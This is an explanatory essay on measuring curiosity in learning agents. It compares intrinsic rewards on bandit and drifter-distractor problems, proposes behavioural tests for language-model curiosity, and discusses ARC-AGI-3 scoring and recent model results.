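Ady found that researchers had proposed many curiosity signals but had seldom compared them in the same situation. The thesis that describes the bookstore grid also introduces the Curiosity Bandits, a family of small problems for comparing these signals. Each problem has one state and a few levers, some more predictable than others. Ady changes only the intrinsic reward and keeps the environment and the learning method fixed, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the reward.

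One of these problems has three levers. The constant lever always gives a reward of 0, and the random lever gives a random reward between −1 and 1. The wave lever gives $\sin(0.001t)$ at step $t$, so its reward repeats about every 6,300 steps. All three rewards average 0 in the long run. Ady follows Schmidhuber's intuition that a curious agent should not pursue patterns that are trivial or impossible to learn, so such an agent should prefer the wave lever.

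The agent estimates the return from each lever with the standard rule that Ady adapted for the bookstore agent. The error $\delta$ in that rule is the payment plus the discounted estimate for the next lever, minus the estimate for the lever just pulled. Every intrinsic reward in the experiment uses $\delta$. A separate part of the agent learns which lever brings the most intrinsic reward and pulls it, but one time in ten it picks a lever at random.

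| What the agent tried to maximise | What it did |
|---|---|
| The payments (for comparison) | Followed the wave, and preferred the constant lever to the random one while the wave was negative |
| Absolute error, the size of $\delta$ | Favoured the random lever, with spells on the wave at its highest and lowest points |
| Signed error, $\delta$ itself | Pulled the wave at its highest points and the constant lever at the wave's lowest points |
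| Learning progress, the recent fall in squared error | Turned to the wave only for short spells at its highest and lowest points |

Absolute error draws the agent to randomness, which is the noisy-TV problem again. Signed error, which a designer might choose to draw an agent towards things that turn out better than expected, can also reward the constant lever. The agent's estimate for that lever includes what it expects to collect afterwards, so when the wave is low, the estimate is too low as well, and pulling the lever turns out better than expected. Learning progress rewarded the constant lever because the agent's estimate for it kept moving towards zero in ever smaller steps, and each smaller error counted as progress.

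None of these rewards made the agent settle on the wave. This result does not refute learning progress in general, because Ady's version measured errors in estimated return, while Oudeyer's robot measured errors in predicting what it would sense next. Ady accepts that such choices affect the results and that a person decided in advance which lever should be interesting.

### Learners that know when to stop learning

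*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent a goal that a tester can measure. In its Drifter-Distractor problem, the agent has to estimate the current average of each of four sources of numbers, but it can look at only one source per step and gets no extrinsic reward.

| Source | What it produces | What an ideal learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same number every time | Looks a few times, then leaves it |
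| Two distractors | Random numbers around 0, with a variance of 1 | Looks until it knows the average, then leaves them |
| Drifter | A number that moves a little at random on every step | Keeps returning |

The constant source is like C's card, and a distractor is like lever D with a bias the agent hasn't learned yet. The drifter is like the lamp in the other room, because the agent's knowledge of it goes out of date.

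After each look, the agent moves its estimate towards the number it saw by a fraction (the learning rate) of the error. One simple intrinsic reward, weight change, is the distance the estimate moves. This reward is misleading when the learning rate is fixed, because the estimate for a distractor keeps changing. The table gives the approximate reward per look for an agent that keeps looking at one source.

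| Learning rate | Reward from a distractor | Reward from the drifter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for both | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 for the distractor, 0.5 for the drifter | 0.008 | 0.15 |

If the agent uses the same learning rate for both sources, it prefers the noise. With suitable rates, it prefers the drifter, the only source it can still learn from. Linke and colleagues set these rates with an existing method called Autostep, which lowers the learning rate when the errors keep changing sign, a pattern that suggests noise. It keeps the rate high when the errors mostly have the same sign, which suggests that the estimate is lagging behind a real change. They call a learner that adjusts itself this way "introspective".

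Over 50,000 steps, agents with fixed learning rates and the weight-change reward spent too much time on the distractors. With Autostep, which adapts the learning rates, the same reward led to nearly ideal choices and the lowest average error of any reward, 0.108. A reward for squared error had the highest, 0.292. Linke and colleagues conclude that a simple reward for the amount of learning works well if the learner can tell when it has stopped learning. In support, they calculate that when a learner's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width, the information it gains from an observation grows with the square of the change in its estimate.

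Learning progress was hard to tune. Linke and colleagues used a version that rewards any change in the average error, including an increase. With fixed learning rates, only one of the twelve settings they tried for its time windows led to good choices, and with Autostep none did. Ady's thesis also shows why a tester should not judge an agent by its choices alone. Slowing down the predictions made an agent with this reward favour the drifter, as it should, but its estimates became less accurate because it learned too slowly.

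These comparisons show each reward at its best. Linke and colleagues tried about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, ran each 200 times, and reported the best settings for each reward. They left out a reward based on visit counts, which would have made the agent look at all four sources equally often. Their problem also doesn't give the agent a particular question to answer, so it cannot test the fourth view of curiosity.

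### Tests for an agent nobody can look inside

Ady could change the agent's drive because it was a separate part of the program. We may not know whether a language model has such a part, so Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each of the four commitments that apply when someone else has chosen what to investigate.

To test whether an agent predicts its environment, the tester asks for a prediction before each action and scores it against the result. On the lever machine, a good agent would be sure of C's card after one look but would never become sure of D's next toss.

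An accurate prediction may come from training rather than from anything the agent has just seen, so another test uses a control agent. The tester gives one agent a set of observations, gives the control none, and compares their errors on results that neither has seen. Suppose lever D's coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and both agents start by giving heads an even chance. If error is measured by how improbable the agent considered the result, each starts with an average error of one bit per toss. If one agent learns the bias from past tosses, its error falls to 0.72 bits while the control's stays at one. If both agents had already learned about coins like this one in training, both would start at 0.72 bits and the observations would make no difference.

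The test for acting to learn offers two actions with similar value for the task, one of which is more informative. An agent that acts to learn should prefer the informative action, and the preference should disappear when the tester removes the signal behind it. Levers C and D suit this test, with C as the informative choice. If a model chose C in 70 of 100 runs, each starting from a fresh context, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a model choosing at random would choose C at least that often in about one of 25,000 such experiments. The tester would also have to swap the order and names of the levers, in case the model prefers the first option or the letter C.

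A designer can remove the signal from agents like those in Ady's ablations by setting a reward to zero. Removing it from a language model may be impossible, because the model's preference for C might have no single source. In that case, a tester could show that the model prefers informative actions but couldn't tell what produces the preference.

The last test checks what the agent retains. The tester clears the agent's context but leaves its files or other lasting memory in place, then asks for predictions again. The predictions should still be accurate. The tester then clears the memory as well, and accuracy should fall back to its starting level. If it doesn't, the agent probably had the information from training or could guess it from the wording of the question.

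Amayuelas and colleagues say that passing these tests shows that a system behaves as the commitments require, but not where or how it makes its predictions. Only the choice between equally rewarded actions bears directly on what the agent is seeking, because an agent could predict well, learn from what it sees and keep what it has learned while looking only for information that helps with its task. Benchmarks for scientific agents, such as DiscoveryWorld and MLAgentBench, mainly score the outcome, so they seldom record the predictions and choices that these tests need.

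### Exploration as part of a score

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves, comes closer to measuring exploration. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. They aim to accept only levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts, although random play may sometimes solve the easy opening level.

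The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes to finish it:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the agent takes, and $h$ is the number taken by a good human player seeing the game for the first time. Both numbers include actions used to learn how the game works as well as those used to carry out a plan. Thinking between actions isn't counted. The foundation caps the credit for beating the human player and gives later levels more weight.

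Suppose $h$ is 20. An agent that explores for 30 actions and then wins in 10 scores 25 per cent, and so does one that learns the rules in 10 actions and then needs 30 to win. The score therefore rewards efficient exploration but doesn't measure it separately. Squaring the ratio leaves blind search with almost no score, since an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human player earns 1 per cent. The 2025 preview penalized extra actions less. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a ranking by levels completed, where the number of actions only broke ties and each game allowed up to 96,000 steps.

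When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Within eight months, a model had scored 100 per cent.

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

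The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the organisation's November figures. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These changes had already made a large difference to an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

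The gap between the two columns is therefore better evidence about memory than about curiosity. The comparison resembles the test that clears an agent's context, but that test would also need to include a condition in which the agent loses its notes, and to measure predictions instead of wins.

The high scores are still strong evidence that current agents can investigate an unfamiliar environment efficiently. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. Varied sampling alone is unlikely to produce this behaviour, which weakens the claim by Amayuelas and colleagues that current agents explore only stochastically.

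The benchmark provides much less evidence about what the agents want. At launch, the official instructions stated that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win, so learning the rules was useful even without an explanation of what winning involved. An agent that plans for reward, like Duff's, therefore has good reason to investigate. Examining an object that doesn't affect the outcome uses extra actions and lowers the score. Agents that need to explore less because they guess well may even score higher. The foundation tries to limit help from training by using private games that differ from the public ones. It also keeps specially designed tools off its official leaderboard, after finding that one such tool raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

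To test for curiosity, designers could add an object to a game that behaves in some learnable way but never affects the result, then let the agent keep playing after it has won, with no further score. An agent interested only in winning would have no reason to touch the object.

### Predictions for the levers

On the lever machine, a tester knows exactly what each pull can teach, so the four views give definite predictions. The table assumes the agent knows the same things about the machine as before, including that D's coin is fair. The reward-seeker has 100 pulls and cares only about payments, which the other agents ignore. The bonus view has two columns because an agent that counts pulls behaves differently from one that seeks surprise. The answer-seeker wants to know the original colour of C's card.

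The last three rows add new situations. In the repeat visit, the agent has seen C's card and can look at it again. In the changed-card test, somebody replaces the card after the agent has seen it and tells the agent about the change. The new card is equally likely to be red or blue. In the second-source test, the agent reads a reliable note giving the card's colour before it has ever pulled C.

| | Reward-seeker | Bonus for rarely pulled levers | Bonus for surprise | Reward for learning | Answer-seeker |
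|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever A | Only if B is a dud | A quarter of pulls | No interest | No interest | No interest |
| Lever B | First, then always if it pays | A quarter of pulls | Perhaps once | Once | No interest |
| Lever C | Never | A quarter of pulls | Perhaps once | Once | Once |
| Lever D | Never | A quarter of pulls | Again and again | No interest | No interest |
| Repeat visit to C | No | Yes | No | No | No |
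| C after the card changes | No | No more often than before | Yes, as readily as D | Yes, once | No |
| C after reading the note | No | Yes | No | No, but still tries B | No, and stops |

The repeat visit identifies the agent that counts pulls, because the others have nothing to gain from a card they have already seen. The changed card separates the agent rewarded for learning from the answer-seeker only if the tester knows the answer-seeker's question, since an answer-seeker that wanted to know the card's present colour would also look again. A tester can find out more about the question by offering a choice between a note about B and a note about C. The agent rewarded for learning has no preference, since each note gives one bit of information, while the answer-seeker always picks the note about C.

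The note could also be right only nine times in ten. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty would then remain, so the agent rewarded for learning would still look at the card after trying B. The answer-seeker would look only if it required more than 90 per cent confidence.

Real agents usually have a task as well as any curiosity, so a tester would want to measure how strong the curiosity is. One way is to offer the agent a choice between looking at C's card and taking a sure payment from A, then repeat the test with fresh copies of the agent and higher payments. The highest payment the agent turns down to see the card shows how much it values learning the colour.

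A reward-seeker that expects someone to ask about the colour later would also give up a payment to see the card, so its choices could match the answer-seeker's. The tester can rule this out by offering C on the last pull and telling the agent that no other task will follow. The reward-seeker should then take the payment from A, or from B if it knows that B pays, while the answer-seeker should still look at the card. This works only if the agent believes the tester.
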